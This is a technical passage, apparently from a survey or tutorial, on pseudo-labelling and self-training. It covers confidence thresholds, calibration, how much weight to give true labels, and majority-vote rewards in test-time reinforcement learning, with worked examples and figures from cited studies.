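with a = 0.75. Coverage is 25 per cent and only 5.3 per cent of the accepted labels are wrong, yet the student's error is 9.8 per cent, worse than with no threshold at all. Unlabelled data are unlimited here, so a shortage of examples cannot be the cause. The threshold favours inputs whose random noise happens to point along the teacher's direction β, and averaging them pulls the student back towards the teacher.

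Cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, is another reason networks learn little from confident examples. Each example pushes up the score of its labelled class with a strength proportional to 1−p, where p is the student's probability for that class, so the push is 25 times as large at p = 0.5 as at p = 0.98. FixMatch, a widely used method, avoids this by labelling a lightly altered image and training the student on a heavily altered copy, about which the student is less certain.

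Bou Dagher, Bu-Dager and Zegarlinski ran a benchmark with no such alteration in *Label-Efficient Learning for Ground-Based Sky-Image Classification* (September 2026). They sorted sky photographs into seven groups, with 10,000 images for training and 9,000 for testing, and trained only a small classifier on top of a fixed pretrained network. After ten epochs on the true labels, this classifier labelled the remaining images, and predictions with a confidence of at least 0.95 joined the true labels for five more epochs. A control model received the same number of extra updates on the true labels alone. The figures are percentages, averaged over five random draws of the labelled set.

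| True labels | Coverage | Accepted labels correct | Test accuracy, first model | Control | With pseudo-labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 34.5 | 94.6 | 63.5 | 65.0 | 64.6 |
| 299 | 43.9 | 97.4 | 70.0 | 70.1 | 69.4 |
| 500 | 53.9 | 96.6 | 70.8 | 70.9 | 70.6 |
| 1,000 | 57.9 | 97.6 | 71.5 | 71.8 | 71.8 |
| 2,001 | 63.1 | 97.3 | 72.4 | 72.8 | 72.9 |
| 3,999 | 66.6 | 97.7 | 73.0 | 73.5 | 73.3 |

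With 100 true labels, the control, which had the extra training but no pseudo-labels, was 1.5 percentage points more accurate than the first model, compared with a gain of 1.1 points with pseudo-labelling. Pseudo-labels never beat the control by more than 0.12 points on average.

The threshold strongly favoured clear skies, the easiest group to classify. With 100 true labels, clear skies made up 22 per cent of the training images but 45 per cent of the accepted ones. Only 4 per cent of the mixed-cloud images passed, and a third of the confident "mixed" labels were correct. Bou Dagher and colleagues conclude that the accepted labels were reliable but added little information.

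A difference between the training and test images may also have contributed. With 3,999 true labels, 89 per cent of all predictions, accepted or rejected, were correct on the unlabelled training images, and 73 per cent were correct on the test images. Adding more labels to the training images could do little about whatever made the test images harder.

### Fixed, class-wise and adaptive rules

FixMatch usually uses a fixed confidence threshold of 0.95. FlexMatch lowers the threshold for classes that the model has learned less well. FreeMatch adjusts a common threshold as the model's average confidence changes, then adapts it for each class. A percentile rule accepts a set share of the predictions, starting with the most confident. SoftMatch keeps every pseudo-label but gives less confident ones less weight, following a bell-shaped curve.

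| Rule | What determines acceptance | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | One confidence level | Few labels from hard classes |
| Class-wise | A lower level for poorly learned classes | Wrong labels where a class really is hard |
| Adaptive | The model's average confidence | Coverage rises with overconfidence |
| Percentile | A set share of the predictions | Many wrong labels from a poor teacher |
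| Soft weights | Weight increases with confidence | Confident mistakes keep nearly full weight |

Tarubinga (2026), in *CW-BASS v2*, compared several of these rules on segmentation, in which a model classifies every pixel of an image. The main experiments used 183 labelled photographs from the Pascal VOC data set and a teacher built on DINOv2, a large network pretrained on unlabelled images. The teacher's confidence was at least 0.95 on 98 per cent of pixels, compared with 53 per cent for an older type of network.

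One of the adaptive rules came from Tarubinga's earlier method. Its threshold depends on the teacher's average confidence c̄:

τ = 0.6/(1 + exp(−0.5(c̄ − 0.5))), with a minimum of 0.3

Even at c̄ = 1, the threshold is only 0.337, so nearly every prediction of a confident teacher passes. Coverage rose from 57 per cent at the start of training to 99 per cent by epoch 8, and then to 100 per cent. A threshold of about 0.33 accepted 99.9 per cent of the teacher's mistakes, compared with 63 per cent for a fixed threshold of 0.95.

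The fixed threshold also ended with 98.9 per cent coverage, so coverage alone hardly distinguishes the two. They differ in the few pixels below 0.95, and Tarubinga's figures imply that the teacher mislabelled about two in five of them.

The next table gives the best score that each rule reached during training, over three runs. The score is the overlap between predicted and true regions as a percentage of their combined area, averaged over classes. The score could be much lower by the end of training. In one run, the class-wise rule's score fell from 84.1 to 77.9.

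| Rule | Mean | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.95 | 86.2 | 84.1–87.4 |
| Adaptive | 84.4 | 84.1–84.5 |
| Class-wise | 83.8 | 83.3–84.1 |
| SoftMatch | 83.0 | 82.2–83.5 |
| Adaptive with a rising minimum | 81.9 | 81.2–82.3 |
| FreeMatch | 79.4 | 79.0–80.0 |

The comparison between the fixed rule and the others is confounded because the fixed rule ran with a different loss on the unlabelled images and an extra altered copy of each. Its lead over the adaptive rule was not statistically significant (p = 0.22), and it lost to that rule in one of the three runs. Still, changing the adaptive rule's constants did not close the gap, and every setting Tarubinga tried scored between 81 and 85. The other five rules shared the same loss and still differed by 5 points, so the nearly equal results that Liu and colleagues saw across thresholds do not hold in general.

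Lowering the threshold for hard classes did not help those classes. In runs with small batches, the six hardest classes averaged 58.6 under the class-wise rule and 59.2 under the adaptive one. A lower threshold might help when most confident labels are correct but few images pass, as happened with the sky images when there were 3,999 true labels. There, 97 per cent of the confident "mixed" labels were correct, but only 23 per cent of mixed-cloud images passed, so there was more to gain. With 100 true labels, most of the confident "mixed" labels were already wrong, and a lower threshold would probably have added more wrong ones.

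The fixed threshold did worse than the adaptive rule with a rising minimum on ADE20K, a harder data set with 150 classes, where only 89 per cent of the teacher's confident labels were correct. It scored 49.1 against 50.6, in a single run each. Tarubinga explains the difference by noting that the adaptive version weights each label by its confidence, which gives mistakes less influence. But that weight is at least 0.95 for every label above the fixed threshold, so it can hardly reduce the influence of confident mistakes. The different loss or the extra pixels may matter more.

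Tarubinga proposes keeping the fixed threshold if at least 95 per cent of the confident labels are correct when checked against held-out true labels, and otherwise switching to the adaptive rule. This test picked the better rule for all six teachers in the study. It was applied after training and used 200 validation images per data set, but in a real run on the 183 photographs, the method would set aside only about nine.

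### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 90 per cent of its predictions with a confidence of 0.9 are correct. If the classifier is calibrated, the accuracy of the accepted labels should equal their average confidence, which is higher than the threshold. In the sky benchmark with 100 true labels, the accepted predictions had an average confidence of 98.4 per cent but an accuracy of 94.6 per cent. Their error rate was 5.4 per cent, more than three times the 1.6 per cent expected from a calibrated classifier.

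Checking this requires true labels that the model did not train on. Tarubinga's ADE20K teacher was 98.4 per cent accurate on confident pixels in its training images but 89.3 per cent accurate on those in held-out images. It would therefore have passed the 95 per cent test only if measured on its training images.

Temperature scaling, the simplest correction, divides the model's raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. With two classes and a constant of 2, a confidence of 0.95 becomes 0.81. The order of the predictions stays the same, so correcting the confidences and keeping the threshold at 0.95 has the same effect as raising the original threshold to 0.997. Under a percentile rule, the correction does not change which predictions pass. Calibration can help an operator choose a sensible cut-off, but temperature scaling cannot separate a confident mistake from an equally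 confident correct answer.

The probabilities a model gives to classes other than its top choice may also contain useful information. *CoVar* (Liu, He and Liu, 2026) distinguishes a prediction that gives 0.90 to one class and 0.10 to a single rival from one that spreads the 0.10 over many classes. An approximation of the loss suggests that the second is more reliable, and that the difference matters more at high confidence. The method sorts predictions by both their confidence and how evenly the remaining probability is spread, then turns the result into soft weights.

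Hard labels also distort estimates made from the pseudo-labelled data. Suppose the marketplace wants to estimate how much higher asking prices are for bicycles than for other items. If 90 per cent of the advertisements labelled "bicycle" are for bicycles, and so are 5 per cent of those labelled otherwise, a true difference of £100 will be estimated as (0.90 − 0.05) × £100 = £85. Kurbucz (2026), in *When to Trust Confidence Thresholding*, derives a general formula for this shrinkage that needs only the unlabelled data, if the probabilities are calibrated. Using the probabilities instead of hard labels avoids the bias. The result applies to regression estimates of this kind, not to classification accuracy.

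### Reusing the rejected examples

The examples that a threshold rejects tend to lie near the boundaries between classes, where a student has most to learn. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues examined a FixMatch run on CIFAR-100 with 200 true labels in *Rescuing Discarded Boundary Samples in Semi-Supervised Learning* (November 2026). They divided each image's distance from the centre of its true class by its distance from the nearest other class centre, so a ratio of 1 marks an approximate boundary. The median ratio was 0.43 for accepted images and 0.99 for rejected ones. The distances come from the network's own internal features, so the ratio is partly another measure of low confidence.

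Lowering FlexMatch's threshold from 0.95 to 0.90 to accept more images raised accuracy on a fixed set of boundary images only from 33.3 to 34.2 per cent, and slightly reduced overall accuracy. Jiang and colleagues instead train a small second network to correct rejected pseudo-labels and predict which corrections will help, then return the most promising examples to training. This raised accuracy on the same images to 46.1 per cent.

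Both the choice of examples and the labels they are returned with affect the error. With 100 true labels, RegMixMatch, another threshold method, had an error of 39.6 per cent on its own and 38.0 per cent with the full method added. The error was 40.3 per cent when the examples were chosen at random, and 44.5 per cent when the chosen examples were returned with their original labels.

The full method lowered the average error in all 30 combinations of five base methods and six settings. The gains ranged from 0.02 to 5 percentage points and averaged 1.5, but many were smaller than the variation between the three runs. The second network learns corrections that reduce the loss on true labels and on confident pseudo-labels, so its training does little to make it correct a mistake that the confident pseudo-labels share.

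### A bound that includes coverage

The bounds for gradually shifting data assume the student trains on a pseudo-label for every input. *Confidence-Guided Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (Heidarizadeh, Awad and colleagues, 2026) analyses loops that reject some inputs. Its bound on the final excess error has separate terms for coverage, label error on the accepted set, the shift between rounds, sample size and regularisation. To control the label error, the analysis assumes either that the confidences are calibrated or that little data lies close to the decision boundary.

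The bound also gives a reason to use percentile rules. A percentile sets coverage directly, whereas a fixed threshold lets coverage change with the teacher's confidence. A fixed percentile would have prevented the rise in coverage to 100 per cent that Tarubinga saw.

Heidarizadeh and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the coverage and label-error terms accumulate only logarithmically with the number of rounds. If the rounds' contributions add up, round k's contribution must shrink roughly in proportion to 1/k. For example, a contribution of 0.02 in every round adds up to 0.40 over 20 rounds, but contributions of 0.02/k add up to only 0.07. The share of rejected inputs would then have to fall from, say, 40 per cent in round 1 to 20 per cent in round 2 and 13 per cent in round 3, while the accepted labels also became more accurate. This fails for the spreading accessory mistake,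 where the share of accepted labels that were wrong rose along with coverage.

### How much weight to give the true labels

Let w be the weight of the true labels in training. With 100 true labels and 4,000 pseudo-labels, using every example equally often gives w = 0.024. Oversampling raises w by repeating the true labels. Reaching w = 0.1 requires using each true label about 4.4 times as often as each pseudo-label.

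If the true labels contribute no error at all, the recursion is

e(k+1) = (1−w)re(k) + c

so λ = (1−w)r. Suppose retraining slightly amplifies the teacher's mistakes, with r = 1.05. At w = 0.024, λ is 1.024 and the error grows. At w = 0.1, λ is 0.945 and the loop contracts. The change comes at w = 1 − 1/r, or about 0.048. But with c = 0.01, the contracting loop settles at 0.01/0.055, or about 0.18, which is barely better than the starting error of 0.20.

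Even this is optimistic, because a model trained on 100 true labels also makes mistakes. If its error is 0.20, the recursion has an extra term of 0.20w. The table gives the resulting floors for c = 0.01.

| Weight on true labels | r = 0.5 | r = 1.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | no floor |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

When r is 0.5, the pseudo-labels are the better source, and more weight on the true labels raises the lowest reachable error. When r is 1.05, more weight lowers it, but the loop never does better than training on the true labels alone. With r fixed, the best weight on the true labels is always at one end of the range. Arazo and colleagues, by contrast, got better results with a moderate number of true labels per batch than with very few or very many. True labels probably also make the student less likely to copy the teacher's mistakes, which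 lowers r itself.

*An analysis of over-sampling labeled data in semi-supervised learning with FixMatch* (Martí i Rabadán, Bujwid and colleagues, 2022) tested oversampling on CIFAR-10. The figures are percentage accuracy, averaged over five runs.

| True labels | Equal sampling | Oversampling | Equal sampling, six times as long | Oversampling, six times as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 73.9 | 83.4 | 86.6 | 85.4 |
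| 250 | 91.4 | 93.0 | 94.0 | 94.4 |
| 4,000 | 94.8 | 94.9 | – | – |

Oversampling the true labels mainly speeds up the start of training. With 250 true labels and equal sampling, only about one image in 180 has a true label. The network stayed close to random guessing for the first 100 epochs because few of its predictions passed the threshold, but it caught up given enough time. The results with 40 labels vary by several points between runs. The experiment also used 5,000 further labelled images to choose the settings and the stopping point, which an operator would not have.

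True labels still matter late in training. Martí i Rabadán and colleagues took networks already trained on true labels and continued training them with only pseudo-labels. Accuracy rose at first, in the best case from 87.4 to 92.9 per cent, then suddenly collapsed to near-random levels. Someone who checked only the early epochs would have seen a clear improvement and missed the collapse.

As the data shift, the true labels go out of date. In the gradual self-training that Wang and colleagues analyse, only the first model trains on them, so w is zero from then on. In *Self-Training with Dynamic Weighting for Robust Gradual Domain Adaptation*, Wang, Cao and colleagues instead change the balance between the old and new data during training. A constant weight on old labels would keep pulling the student towards a boundary that may no longer be right.

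### Retraining from scratch

Each round can train the student from scratch or continue from the previous round's model. Continuing takes less compute but can preserve old mistakes in the parameters. The starting point can matter for a deep network because training can end at many different solutions. It makes no difference for a regularised linear classifier trained to convergence, because the loss has a single minimum that training reaches from any starting point.

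Restarting the student cannot remove mistakes that are already in the labels, as in the segmentation loop of *SemiSAM-O1*. A fair comparison between a fresh student and a continued one must also give both enough training. A fresh student trained for only five epochs may score lower because it has not finished learning, and the control in the sky benchmark shows that extra training can raise accuracy even without pseudo-labels.

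### Keeping or replacing the original data

Some loops generate new inputs as well as labels, as Zhang and colleagues' recommender does. They can add the generated data to the original data or replace the original data with it. The effect of this choice is easy to calculate for a model that estimates an average. The model estimates the average from n real observations with variance σ², generates n new observations around that estimate, and estimates the average again.

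- If each generated batch replaces the previous data, every round adds a new sampling error of variance σ²/n. After k rounds the total is (k+1)σ²/n, which grows without limit.
- If the training set keeps every batch, the newest one makes up only 1/(k+1) of it in round k. The round therefore adds a variance of σ²/(n(k+1)²). The total is (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …)σ²/n, which never exceeds 1.65σ²/n.
- If each round combines the original data, at weight w, with the newest generated batch, the total also stays bounded. At w = 0.1 the limit is about 5.3σ²/n.

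The table gives the variance in units of σ²/n.

| Rounds | Replace | Original data at weight 0.1 | Keep everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 11 | 4.7 | 1.56 |
| 100 | 101 | 5.3 | 1.64 |

Keeping all the data from every round limits the damage, even though the share of real data shrinks towards zero. The drawback is that the training set grows every round. The error in each column never falls below its starting value, because data generated from the model's own estimate contain no new information about the true average. In the recommender, any improvement has to come from another source, such as the filter that removes bad histories.

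This calculation assumes independent sampling errors and a model of the right form. Pseudo-labelling usually meets neither assumption, because its inputs are real and its label errors are often systematic. Keeping everything would also mean keeping old pseudo-labels. Suppose three successive teachers have errors of 20, 10 and 5 per cent, and each labels a new batch of the same size. If the old labels are kept, 11.7 per cent of the combined set is wrong, whereas relabelling all three batches with the latest teacher reduces this to about 5 per cent. So while the teacher is improving, it is better to keep the true labels and replace the pseudo-labels. If the teacher is getting worse, relabelling adds errors to examples that an earlier teacher had labelled correctly.

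## Majority-vote pseudo-labels in language models

A language model answers a maths problem by writing out its reasoning and then a final answer, which could be almost any number. It samples the text randomly, so the answer can differ between attempts. The most frequent answer across several attempts can serve as a pseudo-label, usually called the majority vote even if it has less than half of the votes.

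### From votes to rewards

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, built a training loop on these votes and called it test-time reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to produce responses that earn a reward. "Test-time" means that the model trains on the questions of the test itself, without seeing the true answers. Each round goes as follows:

1. Sample 64 responses to a question and extract the final answer from each.
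2. Take the most frequent answer as the pseudo-label.
3. Keep 32 of the responses for training. Give each one a reward of 1 if its answer matches the pseudo-label and 0 if it doesn't.
4. Update the model to make the rewarded responses more likely and the others less likely.
5. Repeat with the updated model.

The model is its own teacher, and coverage is 100 per cent because every question gets a label.

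The loop raised the accuracy of single responses from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics, from 12.9 to 40.2 per cent on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems. On MATH-500, which has 500 mostly easier problems, accuracy rose from 46.7 to 83.4 per cent. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it fell slightly, from 29.1 to 27.7 per cent.

Much of this gain comes from teaching the model to give in one response the answer it would otherwise reach by voting. In *Label-Free Steering*, Vakada, Li and Ji (2026) report that Qwen2.5-7B scored 45.9 per cent on MATH-500 with single responses, 73.4 per cent by voting without any training, and 77.0 per cent with single responses after training on the votes. Training only about 100,000 of the model's parameters gave almost the same result, 76.7 per cent. This smaller update also raised accuracy on 4,500 other problems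 from 46.3 to 70.9 per cent, so the model had not just memorised answers to the test questions.

Zuo and colleagues emphasise that a trained model can beat the starting model's majority vote. This is possible because the labels change as the model improves, and training on one question can help with another. But it doesn't always happen. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026), Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 19.2 per cent on AIME 2024 by voting over 16 responses without training, and 15.8 per cent with single responses after training.

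### A question with a popular wrong answer

Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a question 40 per cent of the time, one particular wrong answer 45 per cent of the time, and other wrong answers the remaining 15 per cent. With unlimited samples, the most common wrong answer always wins the vote. Responses with that answer get a reward of 1, while correct responses get 0, the same as the other wrong answers.

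Suppose also that each update multiplies the probability of every rewarded response by 1.5 and then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. An update of this form exactly maximises a common training objective, the reward minus a penalty for departing from the previous model. The strength of the penalty determines the multiplier. The table gives the resulting probabilities as percentages.

| Round | Correct answer | Popular wrong answer | Other wrong answers |
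|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 45 | 15 |
| 1 | 33 | 55 | 12 |
| 2 | 26 | 65 | 10 |
| 3 | 19 | 73 | 7 |
| 5 | 10 | 86 | 4 |
| 10 | 2 | 98 | 1 |

Agreement, the share of responses that give the most frequent answer, rises from 45 to 98 per cent as the correct answer almost disappears. This is the same confirmation bias that affects classifiers. Agreement would have risen in the same way if the answer that started at 45 per cent had been correct.

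With 64 samples, the popular wrong answer wins about two thirds of the first votes, and the correct answer wins the rest. When the correct answer wins, its share rises to 50 per cent and the wrong answer's falls to 37.5, so the correct answer will probably win the next vote too. With updates this large, about three runs in ten would end with the model nearly always correct. Sampling more responses makes this outcome less likely, because the wrong answer wins 96 per cent of the first votes with 1,000 samples.

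*Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises majority voting for discarding everything except the winning answer. One alternative is to reward each response in proportion to its answer's share of the votes. In this example, the correct answer would receive 0.40 and the popular wrong one 0.45. The model would still move towards the wrong answer, but the ratio of wrong to correct responses would grow by about 2 per cent per round instead of 50.

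*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) shows that a wide range of other rewards that a model computes from its own outputs, including measures of its confidence, also strengthen the model's initial preferences. Training therefore improves the model on questions where it already prefers the correct answer and makes it worse on the others.

### Two sources of wrong labels

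A vote can produce a wrong label because the model's most likely answer is wrong, or because a limited sample happens to favour a less likely answer. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates these two causes for questions with two possible answers and an odd number of samples, m, which rules out ties.

Let ρ be the probability that a single response is correct. The most likely answer is wrong if ρ is below one half. Write B = 1 in that case and B = 0 otherwise, and let V be the probability that the sampled vote differs from the most likely answer. The probability of a wrong label is exactly

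B + (1 − 2B)V

This equals V when the most likely answer is correct and 1 − V when it is wrong. If γ is the distance between ρ and one half, then

V ≤ exp(−2mγ²)

More samples reduce V towards zero, so the label becomes almost certainly right if ρ is above one half and almost certainly wrong if ρ is below it. The table shows this for γ = 0.1, with figures in per cent.

| Samples | Upper bound on V | Wrong labels if ρ = 0.6 | Wrong labels if ρ = 0.4 |
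|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 71 | 20 | 80 |
| 65 | 27 | 5 | 95 |
| 257 | 0.6 | below 0.1 | above 99.9 |

Let α be the share of questions on which the model's most likely answer is wrong. If every question has a margin of at least γ, the average share of wrong labels after m samples per question differs from α by at most exp(−2mγ²). This bound is loose, but it shrinks exponentially as m grows, so with enough samples the average share of wrong labels is close to α. More sampling cannot reduce α, and finding its value generally requires outside information.

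The analysis holds the model fixed, so it applies to one update at a time. It doesn't predict whether α will rise or fall as training continues, and it gives no contraction factor.

The two-answer assumption matters because most maths problems have many possible answers. A correct answer with 40 per cent of the probability always loses a two-way vote in the long run, but it wins easily if no other answer has more than 10 per cent. Vakada and colleagues give a bound for K possible answers. If the correct answer leads its nearest rival by Δ, a vote over m samples is wrong with probability at most

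(K−1) exp(−mΔ²/2)

With two answers, Δ = 2γ and this becomes the bound of Wang and colleagues. It applies only when the correct answer leads. In the example, the correct answer trails by 5 percentage points, so the bound does not apply. The same argument with the two answers exchanged shows that a large enough sample will almost certainly produce the wrong label.

### Rising agreement and falling accuracy

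Wang and colleagues observed the harmful case when they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on AIME25, the 30 problems from the following year's competition. Hardly any of the pseudo-labels were correct at any point, but agreement rose steadily and approached 1, while accuracy eventually fell from 0.8 per cent to 0. Because the model had so little accuracy to lose, the run is clearer evidence that agreement can rise without improvement than that training destroys an existing ability.

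Other runs in the same study show larger losses. On the mathematics questions of MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge and reasoning test, ordinary majority-vote training reduced the same model's accuracy from 39.5 to 10.9 per cent. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct started at 43.5 per cent on those questions, and its training collapsed before the end. Across five models and six tests, majority-vote training improved accuracy in 23 of the 30 combinations, reduced it in four, and collapsed in three. These figures use the final model from each run; using the best intermediate model would have hidden late collapses.

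Wang and colleagues also tested a method that updates the model more cautiously when the vote on a question is divided, to limit the effect of sampling variation. It matched or beat the best of three existing methods in 24 of the 30 combinations. On AIME25 with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, it collapsed too, as expected if the most likely answers were wrong.

In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) identify wrong labels as the main cause of collapse. They trained three Qwen3 models on mathematics with majority-vote labels. Accuracy rose and then fell sharply, and the share of correct pseudo-labels was already declining before accuracy fell. When they used the true answers to remove the wrong pseudo-labels, training remained stable.

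He et al. found a similar rise and fall with every self-generated reward they tested. The timing of the collapse depended mainly on the starting model, not on the training settings. Small, specialised data sets were safer, and training on them avoided collapse even when all the model's initial preferences were wrong. But a small data set does not always prevent collapse, since the AIME25 run collapsed with only 30 problems. That run made 240 passes through them, which may have given the model more time to learn the wrong labels.

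### Checking answers with tools

Giving more weight to responses that pass an independent check can correct a popular wrong answer. Liao and colleagues use a second language model to turn the calculations in each response into a short Python program and run it. If the program's output matches the response's answer, that response gets extra votes, typically five instead of one.

In the 40/45 example, suppose the check passes half of the correct responses and a fifth of those with the popular wrong answer. Per 100 responses, the correct answer gets 20 × 5 + 20 = 120 votes, and the wrong one gets 9 × 5 + 36 = 81. The check reverses the result even though it misses half of the correct responses. If it passed correct and wrong responses equally often, the wrong answer would still win. That could happen if the response misread the problem and the program repeated the misreading, because correct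 arithmetic would not reveal the mistake.

After training with the check, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 20.8 per cent on AIME 2024, compared with 15.8 per cent with ordinary voting. The method beat ordinary voting in all 15 combinations of model and test, although many of the differences were only 1 to 3 percentage points. The checker judged only about 73 per cent of this model's responses correctly, which explains why giving extra votes to responses that passed worked better than discarding every response that failed. A very weak checker could make the labels less stable than ordinary voting does.

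Without training, the starting model matched the trained model's AIME score of 20.8 per cent by taking a checked vote over 16 responses, but this used 59 times as much text per question. On MATH-500, the trained model scored 74.6 per cent with single responses, against 65.5 per cent for the starting model's checked vote.

The largest improvement came on logic puzzles in which some characters always tell the truth and others always lie. The checker translated each puzzle into formal constraints for a solver. Accuracy started at 52.1 per cent. It fell to 48.6 with ordinary voting but rose to 78.5 with the solver. A solver can test a solution against all the conditions of the puzzle, provided the translation is right. Few tasks outside mathematics, logic and programming have such a complete check.

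### Abstaining when the vote is close

A loop can also reject labels with weak support. *What If Consensus Lies?* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) accepts the leading answer only if it has at least 37.5 per cent of the votes and leads the next answer by more than 12.5 percentage points. If no answer qualifies, the loop can still penalise answers that have less than 12.5 per cent of the votes and that the model generated with above-average uncertainty.

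This rule would reject an exact 45/40 split, but the split varies by chance between sets of 64 responses. The popular wrong answer would lead by enough to be accepted in about 24 per cent of sets, and the correct answer in about 6 per cent. The rule therefore gives no label about 70 per cent of the time, but about four fifths of the labels it does give on this question are wrong, compared with two thirds under ordinary voting. It also accepts any wrong answer with a clear majority.

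Yan and colleagues argue that weak majorities are especially harmful because of how GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, scales rewards. If a share f of the responses match the label, each gets a weight of √((1−f)/f). This is 2 when f = 0.2 and 0.33 when f = 0.9, so each matching response has six times as much influence when support is weak. But fewer responses match in that case, so their combined weight, √(f(1−f)), is only a third larger, at 0.4 against 0.3.

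The new rule mostly improved results. With 32 responses per question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 26.9 per cent on AIME25, compared with 16.8 under ordinary voting. Its average over five tests rose from 41.6 to 49.3 per cent, but most of that difference came from Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems on which ordinary voting had failed. Without Minerva, the average gain was under 3 percentage points. The smaller Qwen2.5-3B scored lower on Minerva with the new rule than with ordinary voting, at 29.5 per cent against 31.6.

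### Buying true labels for selected questions

True labels can correct a wrong majority directly, so the problem is choosing the questions where they help most. Wang, Lu and colleagues measure how much the true label would change the weights GRPO assigns to the responses. In a test where all the true answers were available, choosing the questions with the largest changes improved accuracy more than choosing at random or by how divided the responses were. Training still collapsed under the other two strategies.

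Correcting the label on the 40/45 question would produce 93 per cent of the largest possible change on this measure, because many responses would switch between rewarded and unrewarded. The change would be 75 per cent of the maximum if the correct answer appeared in only 2 per cent of responses, and 50 per cent if it never appeared, in which case there would be no correct response to reinforce.

The method cannot calculate the change before buying the label, so it relies on predictions from two small classifiers. Their inputs include the distribution of answers, response length and the model's internal state. The first predicts whether each pseudo-label is correct, and the loop keeps the labels most likely to be correct, weighted by their predicted reliability. Among the remaining questions, the second predicts where a true label would make the most difference. The loop buys labels for those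 questions and drops the rest from that update. The purchased labels also train the classifiers.

With true labels for 20 per cent of the questions, this method consistently outperformed ordinary voting on mathematics and logic tasks, and its results were substantially closer to those of training with true labels for every question. The stated aim is to maximise the highest accuracy the model reaches at any point in the run, so an operator would also need a way to identify the model at that point.

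### Labels built from easier problems

If a model usually gets a hard question wrong, combining its answers to easier parts may produce a better label than a majority vote over its answers to the whole question. *Compositional Self-Improvement* tests this approach with small networks trained from scratch and with language models of 2 to 9 billion parameters.

In the route-finding task, a network first learned to cross a single room drawn as a grid. To label a longer route, the loop joined the network's routes through individual rooms and added the fixed moves through the corridors between them. The task grew by one room per round for 12 rounds. In the last round, 93.8 per cent of the labels for the newest size were correct, but when the network labelled the same grids directly, every label was wrong.

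A single wrong move can spoil a whole route, so the starting network's accuracy matters a great deal. The table gives percentages averaged over three runs.

| Starting accuracy on one room | Wrong labels for 2 rooms | Wrong labels for 13 rooms |
|---|---|---|
| 58.3 | 68 | 94 |
| 79.9 | 38 | 77 |
| 90.4 | 18 | 49 |
| 99.4 | 1 | 5 |

The network that started at 79.9 per cent ended with an average accuracy of 19.4 per cent on grids of 2 to 13 rooms, while the one that started at 99.4 per cent reached 80.9 per cent. The better network solved only 47 per cent of the 13-room grids. Wrong labels can explain only a small part of that shortfall, and the network had trained on grids of that size for just one round.

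A label built from correct parts can still be wrong if the rule for combining them is wrong. In the addition task, the loop split long numbers into blocks, added each pair of blocks, and wrote the results side by side. This fails whenever a digit has to carry from one block to the next, so by the last of eight rounds only 3.2 per cent of the unfiltered labels for the newest length were correct. Filtering out sums with these carries raised final accuracy on numbers of 8 to 23 digits from 33.5 to 93.7 per cent. The network trained with the filter also learned to solve sums with such carries, even though the filter had excluded them from the composed labels.

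A filter can also leave gaps that the student does not fill. In a third task, the network had to find the longest run of a repeated symbol in a string. The loop joined two strings and used the longer of their runs as the label, which is wrong if an even longer run crosses the join. After filtering, at least 98.8 per cent of the labels were correct in every round, and the final network was 97.6 per cent accurate on strings longer than those it first learned. But its accuracy was close to zero when the run across the join was three symbols longer than any run in either part. No composed label had a run longer than those in the original training strings, so more rounds would not have supplied the missing examples.

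In the language models, too, the accuracy of composed labels depended on the accuracy of their parts. On questions that required linking two facts, 45 per cent of the 2-billion-parameter model's composed labels were correct in the first round, compared with 29 per cent of its direct answers. For the 9-billion-parameter model, the figures were 65 and 53 per cent. Most of the wrong labels had a correct first step and an error in the last step.

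Training may be unnecessary if the method for splitting a problem is also available at test time. With no further training, the starting network solved 88.6 per cent of the larger grids when it crossed one room at a time and the program joined the routes, compared with 80.9 per cent for the trained network on whole grids. Where the combining rule often fails, however, splitting at test time gave only 23.2 per cent, compared with 93.7 per cent for the network trained on filtered labels.

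## Measuring whether a run is improving and deciding when to stop

Coverage, confidence and agreement can all rise while a model gets worse, so an operator can't judge a run from the loop's own output and needs true labels that are kept out of training.

### What to record each round

1. Before the first round, take a random sample of the data that the model will have to classify, label it by hand and set it aside. Keep it out of the unlabelled pool as well, because a model that has trained on its own labels for these examples will tend to repeat them.
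2. After each round, run the new model on the held-out examples. Record its error rate overall and in each class.
3. Apply the acceptance threshold to the same predictions. Record the coverage and the share of accepted labels that are wrong.
4. Save the model and its prediction for every held-out example.
5. Plot each round's error against the error of the round before.

Held-out labels are expensive. The marketplace had only 100 labelled advertisements for training, so a held-out set of 1,000 would need ten times as many. If the budget covers that many, a model trained on most of them might beat the loop.

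### Reading λ and the floor from the plot

Suppose the held-out error starts at 0.180 and is 0.144, 0.1224 and 0.10944 after the next three rounds. These four errors give three points on the plot.

| Error before the round | Error after the round |
|---|---|
| 0.1800 | 0.1440 |
| 0.1440 | 0.1224 |
| 0.1224 | 0.10944 |

If the linear recursion holds, the points lie on a straight line with slope λ. Between the top two rows, the error before the round changes by 0.036 and the error after it by 0.0216, so λ = 0.0216/0.036 = 0.6. The added error is c = 0.144 − 0.6 × 0.180 = 0.036.

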